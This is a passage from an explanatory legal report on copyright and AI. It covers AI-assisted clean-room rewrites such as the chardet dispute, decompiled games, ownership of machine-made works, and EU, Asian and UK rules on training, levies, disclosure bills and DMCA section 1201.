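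1. One team studies the original program and writes a specification of what it does, such as the inputs it accepts and the results it returns.
2. A lawyer or engineer removes from the specification anything that describes the original code too closely.
3. A second team, whose members have never seen the original code, writes a new program from the specification.
4. Testers compare how the two programs behave, and report any differences to the second team without showing it the original code.

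The company records each step so that, if the owner sues, it can show that the second team had no access to the code and so could not have copied it. Any similarities must then come from the task, the specification or chance. The law doesn't require a clean room. A programmer who has read the original can still write a lawful replacement, but will find it harder to prove that any similarities didn't come from copying.

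According to the programmer Simon Willison, this process used to take several teams weeks or months, and AI coding agents can now do a version of it in hours. But an agent may have learned from the original program during training, in which case it isn't a second team in the usual sense.

### The chardet dispute

Chardet is a Python programming library that guesses which character set a text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence that lets anyone use and change the code but requires them to release modified versions under the same licence. Dan Blanchard, who has handled its releases since 2012, wanted looser terms, partly because the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. In March 2026 he released version 7.0.0, a complete rewrite made with Anthropic's Claude, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

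Blanchard first wrote a design document and a list of requirements, according to Techdirt's *Can Agentic AI Coding Tools Finally End Copyright For Software*. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, recounts the rest of his defence. Blanchard started Claude in an empty folder without the old code and told it not to base anything on code under the LGPL or the stricter GPL. A comparison tool then found almost no similarity between the old and new versions.

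Pilgrim objected that this was not a clean-room rewrite, because Blanchard knew the old code well. Claude had almost certainly been trained on earlier versions of it. Willison also noticed that Claude had opened some of the LGPL code during the work.

Pilgrim is right that neither Blanchard nor Claude could serve as a second team that had never seen the original, so Blanchard can't win by denying access. Pilgrim would still have to show that version 7.0.0 contains a substantial amount of protected expression from the earlier versions. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, said that as far as he knew nobody had identified any.

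A low score from a comparison tool doesn't settle that question. Corbet points out that if Claude had translated chardet into another language, such as Lisp, the text would look very different, but most people would still consider the translation derived from the original. A court would need to compare the programs' structure as well as their text, using the method from *Altai*. Blanchard's version also keeps the old commands so that other programs can use it without changes, but *Google v. Oracle* gives him a good fair use argument for keeping them. He should win unless someone finds copied code or structure.

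The model's exposure matters less for commercial programs whose owners keep the code secret. A model trained on public text has probably never seen Photoshop's code, so it is closer to a real second team when it rewrites Photoshop than when it rewrites chardet. Open-source programmers, who published their code so that others could learn from it, have better evidence that the model had access to their work than companies that kept their code secret.

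They may also have more to lose. Copyleft depends on copyright, which leaves a company that dislikes the licence to either accept it or pay programmers to write a replacement. 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* describes Malus.sh, a website that will write the replacement for a small fee. Its makers intended it as satire, but it works and makes money. The law professor Clark Asay argues in *Artificial Code* that AI tools trained largely on open-source code now threaten the legal basis of open source. It was always legal to write an independent program that did the same job, and the threat arises because AI makes this cheaper.

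### Rebuilt games and office software

AI has also made it much easier to reconstruct old video games, but the copyright position is quite different. In matching decompilation, hobbyists take a game's machine code and write readable source code that compiles to exactly the same machine code. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that this suits AI agents because every attempt either matches the original or doesn't, so an agent can keep trying for hours without a person checking its work.

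In autumn 2026, projects to rebuild *GoldenEye 007*, *Super Smash Bros. Melee* and *Halo* all reached major milestones. One developer used seventeen AI agents to rebuild a 2009 *Call of Duty* game in playable form. TechSpot cautions that many of these projects rest on five or six years of volunteer work, and that the agents mostly finished the last part. On 15 October, the website decomp.dev, where hobbyists tracked their progress, announced that it was closing. According to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), the site's administrator complained that people were taking unfinished projects and completing them with AI instead of contributing to them.

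A matching decompilation is almost the opposite of a clean room. The agent works directly from the original and succeeds only when its code compiles into an identical copy. Agents have made these projects easier, but no more lawful. *Sega v. Accolade* might excuse someone who privately reconstructs part of a game to find out how it communicates with a console, but it would do much less for someone who publishes the whole reconstruction. Some projects leave out the artwork and music and make players supply their own copy of the game, which reduces the copying but doesn't remove the copyright claim over the code.

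Clones of office software can have a better defence. In October the developer Brandon Thomas released free replicas of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, and then versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, all written with Claude Opus 5.5, as TechSpot's *The developer who cloned Photoshop using AI* reports. Koebler says such clones are in a "copyright grey zone". They are fairly safe from an infringement claim if the model worked only from the programs' behaviour and manuals, because copyright doesn't protect the idea of a spreadsheet or a method of cropping a picture. In 1995 the appeals court in Boston held that even the menu commands of the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 were an unprotected method of operation, and an equally divided Supreme Court left that ruling in place. If the model worked from decompiled code, the owners could compare the two programs for copied structure.

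A clean room also doesn't protect against claims that someone copied what appears on the screen. Small game developers told 404 Media that people are using AI to clone their games without copying the code. In 2012 a New Jersey judge ruled against a company that had written its own code for a version of *Tetris*, because it had copied the look of the pieces and the board. Copyright protects a game's artwork, characters and other creative visual details, but not its rules.

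### Style, voice and name

Anyone may also copy a writer's style, even if a model can imitate it easily, so a reader may ask for a dry, comic mystery set in a fishing port, like Nora Pike's. The result can infringe copyright if it also copies her detective, detailed plots or sentences.

The Copyright Act explicitly limits copyright in a sound recording to the recorded sounds, so a singer who imitates them perfectly in a new recording doesn't infringe that copyright, though the singer may need a licence for the song. In 2023 an anonymous musician released a song with AI-made imitations of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. It quickly disappeared from streaming services after copyright notices that Lemley calls "somewhat dubious".

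Singers have a better claim under the right of publicity, which under state law stops others from exploiting a person's identity commercially. In 1988 Bette Midler won an appeal against Ford's advertising agency, which had hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her after Midler turned down the job. Tennessee amended its law in 2024 to cover AI imitations of a person's voice. In 2025 a New York judge let two voice actors sue the AI company Lovo under state law for cloning their voices, but rejected their argument that the clones infringed copyright in their recordings.

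Pike has no comparable right in her prose style. She could still sue a seller who put her name on a machine-written mystery as if she had written or approved it, because federal trademark law forbids false endorsement. A judge has let several artists pursue such a claim against Midjourney, which had publicised a list of artists whose styles its program could imitate. A label that truthfully describes a book as an imitation of Pike would be harder to challenge. These laws stop sellers from exploiting a person's voice or misleading buyers, but they don't prevent honest, anonymous imitation.

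### Who owns what the machine writes?

The imitator might not own the result either. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal trial judge upheld the refusal in 2023. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that US copyright requires a human author. It noted that the Copyright Act measures copyright's term by the author's life, lets the author's family inherit rights and requires a signature to transfer ownership, none of which makes sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

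The appeals court did not decide how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked alone. The Office takes a strict view. It refused to register a picture whose maker had revised his instructions to Midjourney more than 600 times, unless he gave up any claim to the parts the program had made. It registered a comic book's text but not its AI-generated images. In 2025 it concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone did not give a user enough control over the result.

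Lemley notes that most image generators add a random number to each request, so even a careful prompt gives a different picture each time. This supports the Office but isn't decisive, because a wildlife photographer can't control when a bird takes off and still owns the photograph. But the photographer chooses the angle, framing and moment, while someone who types a short prompt leaves nearly all such choices to the program. A person who rewrites or rearranges the output can own those changes.

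In the chardet dispute, Blanchard says he designed, reviewed and tested version 7.0.0 but wrote none of the code by hand. If Claude made most of the expressive choices, the rule may leave much of that version without copyright, and Blanchard couldn't enforce even the MIT licence's requirement to keep its notice. He probably wouldn't mind, since he wanted fewer restrictions. It would matter more to a company that used AI to clone a rival's software and sold the clone, because others could copy its code. The company could protect itself by keeping the code secret on its own servers. A publisher of machine-written mysteries couldn't do the same, because it can't sell a book without letting people read it.

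### Does copyright need new tests?

Lemley thinks this rule turns copyright upside down. Someone who asks for a painting of a comet over a beach at sunset supplies an idea, and the program supplies the brushstrokes, colours and composition. Copyright protects neither contribution, because the first is an idea and no human made the second. Lemley would give limited protection to detailed and creative prompts, but he accepts that this would leave most of what makes the picture attractive unprotected.

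He also argues that similarity would then become poor evidence of copying. Suppose two people separately ask Midjourney for an impressionist painting of penguins having a picnic on a beach. Their pictures may look alike because they had the same idea and used the same program, although neither saw the other's work. If the first sues the second, a jury comparing the pictures could wrongly infer copying. Lemley therefore wants courts to require better evidence that the second person had access to the first one's prompt. Such evidence would often be hard to find because prompts are usually private.

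Existing law reaches the right result for the penguins. Independent creation is a complete defence, and a court following *Altai*'s method would filter out both the shared idea and the parts that no human made. Lemley's concern about evidence is more persuasive, because judges and juries are used to inferring copying from similarity, as in George Harrison's case. But AI companies often keep records of what users typed, and courts could use these to determine whether one person copied another's prompt more reliably than by comparing two pictures.

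His argument also has less force when a human wrote the original. Stein could apply New York's usual test to a ChatGPT summary of Martin's novel because Martin had invented the plot and characters. Fontana asked the ordinary question of whether any of chardet's old expression survives in the new version. The answers may be uncertain, but lawyers had the same difficulty with silent films and *Abie's Irish Rose*.

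The existing tests can't restore the head start that authors used to have. Lemley suggests that copyright may matter less once creative work is cheap to produce. That is plausible for stock pictures and advertising jingles, but less so for a newspaper that spends $50,000 investigating the harbour's accounts. AI makes the article cheaper to write, but most of the money went on finding the facts, which copyright has never protected. A right in the facts would help the newspaper recover its costs, but would also let it stop everyone else in the port from reporting that $212,000 was missing.

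## Which rules have legislatures written or proposed for AI training?

Legislatures, unlike judges, could give newspapers a right in facts or make developers pay novelists for copying that the law now excuses. The US Congress has so far done neither, so American judges are applying a statute from 1976. Most other countries list in advance the uses that need no permission, and several have added AI training, or something close to it, to their lists.

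### Closed lists and the three-step test

Training on protected works is generally illegal in the European Union unless a specific exception allows it (Verfassungsblog, 2025), while American developers can plead the general defence of fair use. A 2001 EU directive lists twenty-one exceptions, including quotation, parody and some copying by libraries, which national parliaments can't add to.

Google won its book-scanning case in New York in 2015 under fair use, but in 2009 a Paris court had ordered it to pay the publisher La Martinière €300,000 for scanning its books and showing extracts. The nearest French exception was for short quotations, and the court held that the extracts didn't qualify. A librarian can see what is allowed more easily from a list of exceptions than from fair use's four factors, but legislatures have to amend the list whenever a new technology creates a new reason to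 copy.

Treaties also restrict which exceptions a legislature can enact. The Berne Convention has contained the three-step test since 1967, and TRIPS extended it in 1994 from copying to the owner's other rights. Under the test, an exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. EU law also requires judges to respect the test when they apply an exception, so an owner can argue that the exception doesn't cover a particular use.

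In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel applied the test to an American law that let many businesses play broadcast music without paying. The panel found the law far too broad to count as a special case, because it covered most bars and restaurants and nearly half of all shops. It also found that the law took away fees that songwriters would normally collect. Despite losing, the United States kept the law and paid compensation for three years.

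The second step is the hardest for AI training to satisfy. If developers already buy licences to train on news archives, an exception takes away sales that publishers normally make. But developers may buy those licences only because they fear that the law requires it, the same circularity that troubled the judges in *Texaco*. Payment can help an exception pass the third step, but only if it has already passed the second. The 1967 conference gave the example of a company that makes many photocopies for its own use, which might be acceptable if the company paid fairly.

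### The EU's mining exceptions

In 2019 an EU directive added two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access, and an owner can't use a contract to stop them. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires.

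Copyright owners can opt out of article 4 but not article 3. Jones Day's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright* (2025) mentions metadata, contract terms and technical measures as ways to opt out. For works on the open web, the directive calls for a machine-readable opt-out. This is usually robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that automated programs should not access.

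The EU adopted these rules three years before ChatGPT appeared, and lawyers disagree about whether they cover generative models. According to Jones Day, a 2025 study for the European Parliament concluded that they don't, because generative training reproduces and absorbs expression instead of merely analysing it. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* reaches a similar conclusion by applying the three-step test, because machine-written substitutes can affect the normal exploitation of the originals.

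Text+'s *Why the training of Large Language Models falls within the scope* replies that the legislature's intention matters more than the technical details. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under article 4. That duty would make little sense if article 4 did not apply to training. This is the better argument, but it shows only that the exception can cover training, not that it covers every copy a developer makes. Italy removed the doubt in its own law with a 2025 statute, cited by Euroconsumers (2026), that expressly applies the mining exceptions to AI models.

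The AI Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training content. Both duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Under the Act's preamble, the policy on opt-outs should cover any model sold in the EU, wherever its developer trained it. This is awkward because copyright law is territorial. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of academics, points out that the directive protects private rights country by country, while the AI Act regulates products as a condition of selling them in the EU. A developer that ignores an opt-out while training in Texas may therefore face enforcement by the Commission without having infringed any European copyright.

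### A photographer against LAION

In the leading case on the two exceptions, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit, in Hamburg after finding one of his pictures in a free dataset it had published. The dataset contained 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a description. To build it, LAION downloaded the pictures and used software to check that the descriptions matched.

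He lost in September 2024 under Germany's version of article 3. The Hamburg Regional Court reasoned that making a dataset is a step towards research, and that LAION's work didn't become commercial because companies could use the dataset. The appeal court agreed in December 2025 and held that article 4 also excused LAION. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The dispute over article 4 was about whether the website where LAION found the picture had opted out in machine-readable form. The site's terms banned the use of "automated programs", but in ordinary English. The first court had suggested that this might count as machine-readable if software could understand it. The appeal court thought that software couldn't do so well enough in 2021, when LAION made its copy. On this reasoning, an opt-out in plain English becomes more effective as language models improve.

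The European Copyright Society had warned that providers of commercial models might use the research exception to avoid opt-outs, and LAION's victory under article 3 illustrates that risk. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on LAION's data and had helped to fund the organisation. But the dataset contains links rather than pictures, so a company that uses it has to download the pictures again and needs its own legal basis for doing so. The risk is greater when a research body hands over the works themselves or a finished model.

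### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The EU's Court of Justice now has its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v. Google*. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it began. Like Company runs a free Hungarian news site funded by advertising. In July 2023 it reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Google's chatbot to summarise the article. The answer described a 25-metre-long pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article.

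Like Company bases its claim on a right that the 2019 directive gave press publishers over internet companies' online use of their publications, not on copyright in its articles. The right lasts two years and doesn't cover very short extracts. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether Google infringed this right by training on the articles and by giving users the answers.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He thinks the court should refuse to answer the questions about training, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He adds that the right wouldn't cover training in any case, because training isn't an "online use" of a press publication.

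Advocate General Szpunar answers the questions anyway, but warns that some of his views on such points are provisional. He accepts that training involves reproducing works, but concludes from the wording, context and purpose of article 4 that the mining exception covers it (Szpunar 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). The exception's conditions still apply, so a developer may not take works from obvious pirate sites or get around technical locks, and must respect opt-outs (Cornelißen 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a way to opt out, and even a sentence in a site's terms if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

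This is stricter about pirated books than Judge Chhabria was in *Kadrey*. Meta's downloads from Library Genesis would probably fail the first condition, whatever Meta used them for.

Szpunar finds that training passes the three-step test because it is a special case, doesn't conflict with normal exploitation and doesn't unreasonably prejudice owners. As Schrepel (2026) records in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, he acknowledges some of the contrary evidence, namely that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce the income from it. But he notes that copyright doesn't protect anyone against competition as such, and that individual licences would be expensive to negotiate. The opt-out supports his conclusion, because an owner who wants to sell licences can reserve the right to do so. That support is weaker for a novel that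 others have quoted or copied on sites the novelist doesn't control.

The opinion discusses "the trained model in itself" separately from the copies made before and during training, though it places both under the heading that training involves reproduction. In the GEMA case, the Munich court held that weights containing memorised lyrics are a copy. If the same is true of weights containing a memorised novel, article 4 may not let a developer keep them for long. It allows copies to be kept only while the mining requires them, and selling access to a finished model is hard to describe as mining.

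### When a chatbot's answer infringes

The Advocate General gives more attention to Gemini's answers, which it writes from current web pages it fetches. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he would leave facts free to use, because the right protects a publisher's investment and not a monopoly over the news. A publisher could object if the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by evading a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

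Under the new European right, the plain summary of the story about the $212,000 missing from the harbour accounts would be lawful, even if it satisfied every reader, because it took only facts. The summary that kept the reporter's joke about lobsters and the calculator could infringe. An American court comparing the protected expression would probably draw the same distinction, so the European right gives newspapers little extra help against the summaries that cost them most.

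If a chatbot's answers about an article systematically contain such copying, the provider also infringes the publisher's right to make the article available to the public. The provider is responsible if the copying is part of its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures to prevent the copying. This makes it hard to argue, as Anthropic did in the American lyrics case, that the user who asks for a text is the infringer.

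The dolphin example probably won't win Like Company its case. Rijo reports that the Advocate General doesn't think it meets his test. The swimming pool in the answer was invented, so it wasn't copied from the article. The answer may have misled the reader and embarrassed the newspaper, but the press publishers' right doesn't cover those harms.

His opinion doesn't bind the court. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation. AFP's *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026) says a judgment should come within about six months and that the judges usually follow such opinions. They may say nothing about training if they accept that the questions are hypothetical.

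### Can publishers really refuse?

The Advocate General believes his rule leaves publishers in "a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Thibault Schrepel, a competition law scholar, thinks the Advocate General assumed this without checking. Schrepel counts 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. None cites a competition authority, although five authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020.

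The strongest evidence against the claim is in the opinion. Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results. If the harbour newspaper gets 40 per cent of its readers from Google, it risks losing all of those readers by blocking the bots. Google loses only one source among thousands and can usually find the same facts elsewhere.

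Schrepel is right about small publishers, though Google offers them a partial opt-out. Its Google-Extended setting lets a site refuse to have its pages used for Gemini while staying in the search engine, which weakens his point about the chatbot in this case. The setting helps less with the AI answers above Google's ordinary search results, which it wasn't designed to control. A large group of publishers acting together would also have more power than one local paper, especially over news that nobody else has.

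Belgium has tried to strengthen publishers through supervised negotiations with internet companies. In a second opinion, on 19 November, the same Advocate General accepted that a country may require such negotiations and make the companies disclose the information needed to work out a price. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) adds that both sides must remain free not to sign. The information helps a publisher to name a price, but it doesn't help much if the company loses little by refusing a deal.

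### Japan, Singapore, Australia and Britain

Other countries have drawn the line in quite different places.

| Rule | Who may copy for training | Can the owner opt out? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, article 3 (2019) | Research and heritage institutions | No | Lawful access, and a scientific purpose |
| EU, article 4 (2019) | Anyone | Yes | Lawful access |
| Japan, article 30-4 (2018) | Anyone | No | The purpose is not to enjoy the expression, and the copying doesn't unreasonably harm the owner |
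| Singapore, section 244 (2021) | Anyone | No | Lawful access, and no other use of the copies |
| UK, section 29A (2014) | Anyone doing non-commercial research | No | Lawful access |
| Australia | Nobody under a specific exception | Not needed | The owner's permission |

Japan's rule, article 30-4, comes closest to the principle of non-expressive use. It allows people to use a work in any way necessary, including for data analysis, if they don't aim to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. According to guidance that Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published in 2024, a developer loses this protection if it also aims to reproduce the creative expression in its training data. A company that trained a model further on Nora Pike's eight novels to make it repeat her scenes could not rely on the rule. A company that wanted only her dry style would have a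 better case, since copyright doesn't protect style in Japan either.

The second condition in the Japanese rule protects copyright owners from unreasonable harm. The agency's example is a database sold for data analysis, which a developer can't copy for that purpose without paying. The outcome resembles the one in *ROSS*, but the Japanese test depends on what the owner sells, not on whether the developer's product competes with it.

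Singapore's section 244 is easier for a developer to apply because it has no enjoyment test. A company that lawfully subscribes to a news archive may copy it for computational analysis, and any term in the subscription that forbids this is void. The statute's example of such analysis is using pictures to train a program to recognise images. The company may not get around a paywall, and it may share its copies only to let others check the results or collaborate on the research. Singapore also has an open-ended fair use defence modelled on the American one, so a developer that fails to meet a condition of section 244 can still argue fair use in court.

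Australia refused to follow either country. Its Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the idea of a text and data mining exception in August 2025. That October the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out and asked a group of interested organisations to consider, among other things, a paid collective licence. Australian authors can therefore still refuse to let developers train on their work, but this right mainly covers training done in Australia.

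Britain's 2014 exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial work. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) traces this limit to the research provision in the EU's 2001 directive. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out, much like article 4 of the EU's 2019 directive. Musicians and writers campaigned against it. Only 3 per cent of online respondents supported the proposal, while 88 per cent wanted developers to need a licence in every case, though respondents were self-selected and the figures don't measure public opinion. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option, so the 2014 exception remains unchanged.

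The Getty case exposed a weakness shared by the British and Australian positions. A developer can train a model in a more permissive country and then offer it in Britain or Australia. Neither country can use copyright law to make training licences pay well unless it also regulates models trained abroad, as the EU tries to do through the AI Act.

### Paying authors without asking them

Several proposals would give copyright owners money or information rather than simply allowing or banning AI training. Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, made one in 2023, and an Indian government committee published another in December 2025.

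| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives the money | How to set the shares | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's compulsory licence | Developers that earn money from AI | Owners, through one central collecting body | Officials set the rate, and societies for each kind of work divide the money | Owners can't refuse |
| Senftleben's levy | Companies that offer generative AI | Human creators, through collecting societies | The societies fund grants and other support | Authors of the copied works may get nothing |
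| Opt-in consent | Developers | Owners who agree | Each contract sets a price | There are too many owners to ask |
| Disclosure | Developers pay for the record-keeping | Nobody | There is nothing to share | It exposes trade secrets without paying authors |

Under the Indian plan, a developer could train on any work it can lawfully access, and would owe a percentage of its worldwide revenue in royalties once it began to earn money from the model. Nasscom, which represents Indian technology companies, dissented from the committee's report and asked instead for a text and data mining exception with an opt-out.

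A compulsory licence removes the need to find millions of owners and leaves no work out of the training data, but each author would receive little. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue paid 1 per cent, it would owe $200 million. Divided equally among ten million works, that is $20 each, or $160 for Pike's eight novels. Dividing the money by sales instead would favour famous authors. Payments can't simply be based on what each work contributed, because removing one novel from the training data would hardly change the model.

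The plan's weakest part is that it takes a share of worldwide revenue. India can reasonably ask for a share of what developers earn in India or gained from Indian works. But if twenty countries each took 1 per cent of the same worldwide revenue, a developer would owe 20 per cent of everything it earned, much of it repeated payment for the same books. A more basic objection is that copyright holders cannot refuse, so a novelist who hates the idea of training a machine to replace her would have to accept the $160.

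Senftleben proposes a levy on what generative systems produce rather than on training. Providers would pay it when they offer systems whose writing, pictures or music can replace human work, and collecting societies would use the money to support human creators. Germany has charged a similar levy on recording equipment since the 1960s because it couldn't police copying at home. A levy on products sold in Europe would apply wherever the model was trained, so developers couldn't avoid it by training elsewhere.

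The levy is the only one of these proposals aimed at market dilution. Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* warns authors against using dilution to argue that training fails the three-step test. Winning that argument would remove the text and data mining exception but might not bring authors any money, because developers could train on open-access works instead and still flood the market. A levy would still collect money from those developers.

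The drawback of such a levy is that it has little to do with copying. A developer that had licensed every work in its training data would pay again, and a collecting society might give the money to a young poet whose work was never used to train a model. That is a defensible way to support the arts, but it is closer to a tax than to copyright. European law may also limit such a levy. A Belgian law gives performers and authors a payment from streaming and video-sharing services that they can't sign away. In his opinion on that law, the Advocate General accepted the principle but required safeguards against paying twice for the same use. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he also said that the total must be proportionate and that creators must be able to let people use their work for nothing. A levy on all generative AI would be hard to reconcile with the last requirement,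 because someone who gives her stories away can't excuse a provider from paying.

### Asking first, and opening the records

In July 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would forbid companies from training AI on copyrighted works or personal data without express consent, and would let people sue companies that did. This approach would give authors the most control, but it would also involve all the costs of individual licensing.

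The Nordic countries have long used a compromise called extended collective licensing. A society that represents many of the copyright owners in a field negotiates a licence, and the law extends it to owners who never joined, though any of them can withdraw. For books, this would be more practical than opt-in consent and fairer than a licence that owners cannot refuse, but it depends on having a society that really represents the field. Spain's government drafted such a scheme for AI training in 2024 and dropped it within months after artists complained that they had not been consulted.

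Disclosure costs less, and an author can't use her other rights unless she knows that a developer copied her book. The EU's summaries show how hard it is to decide how much detail to require. A large provider has to name the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of text it scraped from them, but not individual works. A newspaper can therefore look for its own website, but Pike can't tell whether her novels were copied. Cornelißen notes that the Advocate General nevertheless points owners to these summaries to check that developers have respected their opt-outs.

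Since January 2026, California has required developers to give a more general description of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. Two bills in Congress would go further. The CLEAR Act, from Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis, would require developers to notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works in their training data before they release a model. The TRAIN Act, from Senator Peter Welch, would let a copyright owner subpoena the relevant records if she believes in good faith that a developer used her work. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise.

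The TRAIN Act is the more workable of the two. A complete list of the works in fifteen trillion tokens of text would have billions of entries, many with no known author, and would show rivals what a company had collected. With a subpoena, the developer has to search only for the works that someone asks about. Pike wouldn't get any money from it, and whether the copying was fair would remain undecided, but she could find out whether she has a case before spending money on a lawsuit. If Congress doesn't pass these bills by 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

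## What can stop the exceptions from working in practice?

An exception makes copying lawful, but the copyright owner doesn't have to make copying possible. Suppose a historian buys a film on disc and wants a computer to measure how much of the dialogue goes to women. Copying the film for this should be fair, because nobody watches the copy. But encryption protects the disc, and breaking it violates a separate law. If she streams the film instead, the service's terms probably forbid copying. And if the studio sues, she may not be able to afford to defend herself, even if her copying was fair.

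### Digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, forbids people to get around a measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work, such as the encryption on a disc. It also bans the sale of tools for getting around either these measures or ones that only prevent copying. Section 1201 doesn't forbid the act of getting around a measure that only prevents copying, as Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026) explains.

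Fair use excuses only infringement, so it is not a general defence to violating section 1201. Someone who breaks an access control violates that section even if everything she then does with the work is fair. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York applied section 1201 to a program that decrypted DVDs. The court reasoned that fair use doesn't guarantee the most convenient way of copying, and that a critic could still point a camera at the screen. That may be enough for a short clip, but a historian who wanted to analyse 10,000 two-hour films this way would have to record day and night for more than two years.

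Appeals courts disagree about whether breaking a digital lock is illegal only when it is connected with copyright infringement. In 2004 one court allowed a company to sell remote controls that bypassed the code on a rival's garage door openers, because people who open their own garages don't infringe any copyright. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2010 that no connection with infringement is needed.

Congress also created what the final rule in the Federal Register (2024) calls a "fail-safe". Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can exempt particular kinds of works and uses from the ban. Applicants must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses over the next three years. According to Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), one current exemption lets researchers affiliated with a university break locks for text and data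 mining if they obtained the works legally and keep the copies secure. This would help the historian if she works at a university.

This exemption does not help freelance historians or start-ups. It also covers only the act of breaking the digital lock, so nobody may sell the university the software to do it. The Librarian of Congress did not grant it until 2021.

The Copyright Office refused an exemption requested by people who test AI systems for bias and other faults, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). It reasoned that the main obstacle to this testing was the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

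The next exemptions are due in October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* lists forty-three renewal petitions. The Office intends to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. ARL (2026), an association of research libraries, confirms that the mining exemption is among those set for renewal.

### *Green v. Department of Justice*

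Matthew Green, a computer scientist, and Andrew Huang, an inventor, sued the government in 2016 to have section 1201 struck down. They argued that fair use is protected speech and that the section stifles too much of it, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ*. They also called the exemptions a form of censorship, because people must ask an official before they can speak.

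The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments in August 2024. Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA* explains that the court treated breaking a lock as conduct rather than speech. The Association of American Publishers, which supported the government, highlights the court's comparison with a law against trespass.

The comparison works for someone who breaks into a newspaper's paid archive, but it is weaker for the historian, who owns the disc and enters nobody else's property. Green and Huang challenged the whole statute, and much of what it forbids, such as decrypting films to sell pirated copies, has little to do with free speech. The ruling therefore leaves some room for a challenge by someone whose own fair use the law prevents, though Green and Huang had already lost an argument of that kind in 2022.

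### Contracts that forbid what copyright allows

ProCD spent more than $10 million compiling a telephone database from over 3,000 directories. It sold the database on disc to consumers for about $150 and charged businesses more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and sold access to the listings online. Under *Feist*, copyright does not protect such listings, but the licence in the box prohibited commercial use.

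In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence. Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright. Judge Frank Easterbrook held that a contract doesn't create such rights, because copyright binds everyone while a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Someone who found the disc in the street could copy the listings freely. Easterbrook also thought buyers benefited, since without the licence ProCD might have had to charge consumers the business price.

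Easterbrook's distinction is sound for a contract that two companies negotiated. It is less convincing when every buyer must accept the same terms, because then hardly anyone may copy the work. In 2003 another appeals court enforced a licence that banned reverse engineering, which *Sega v. Accolade* had treated as fair use.

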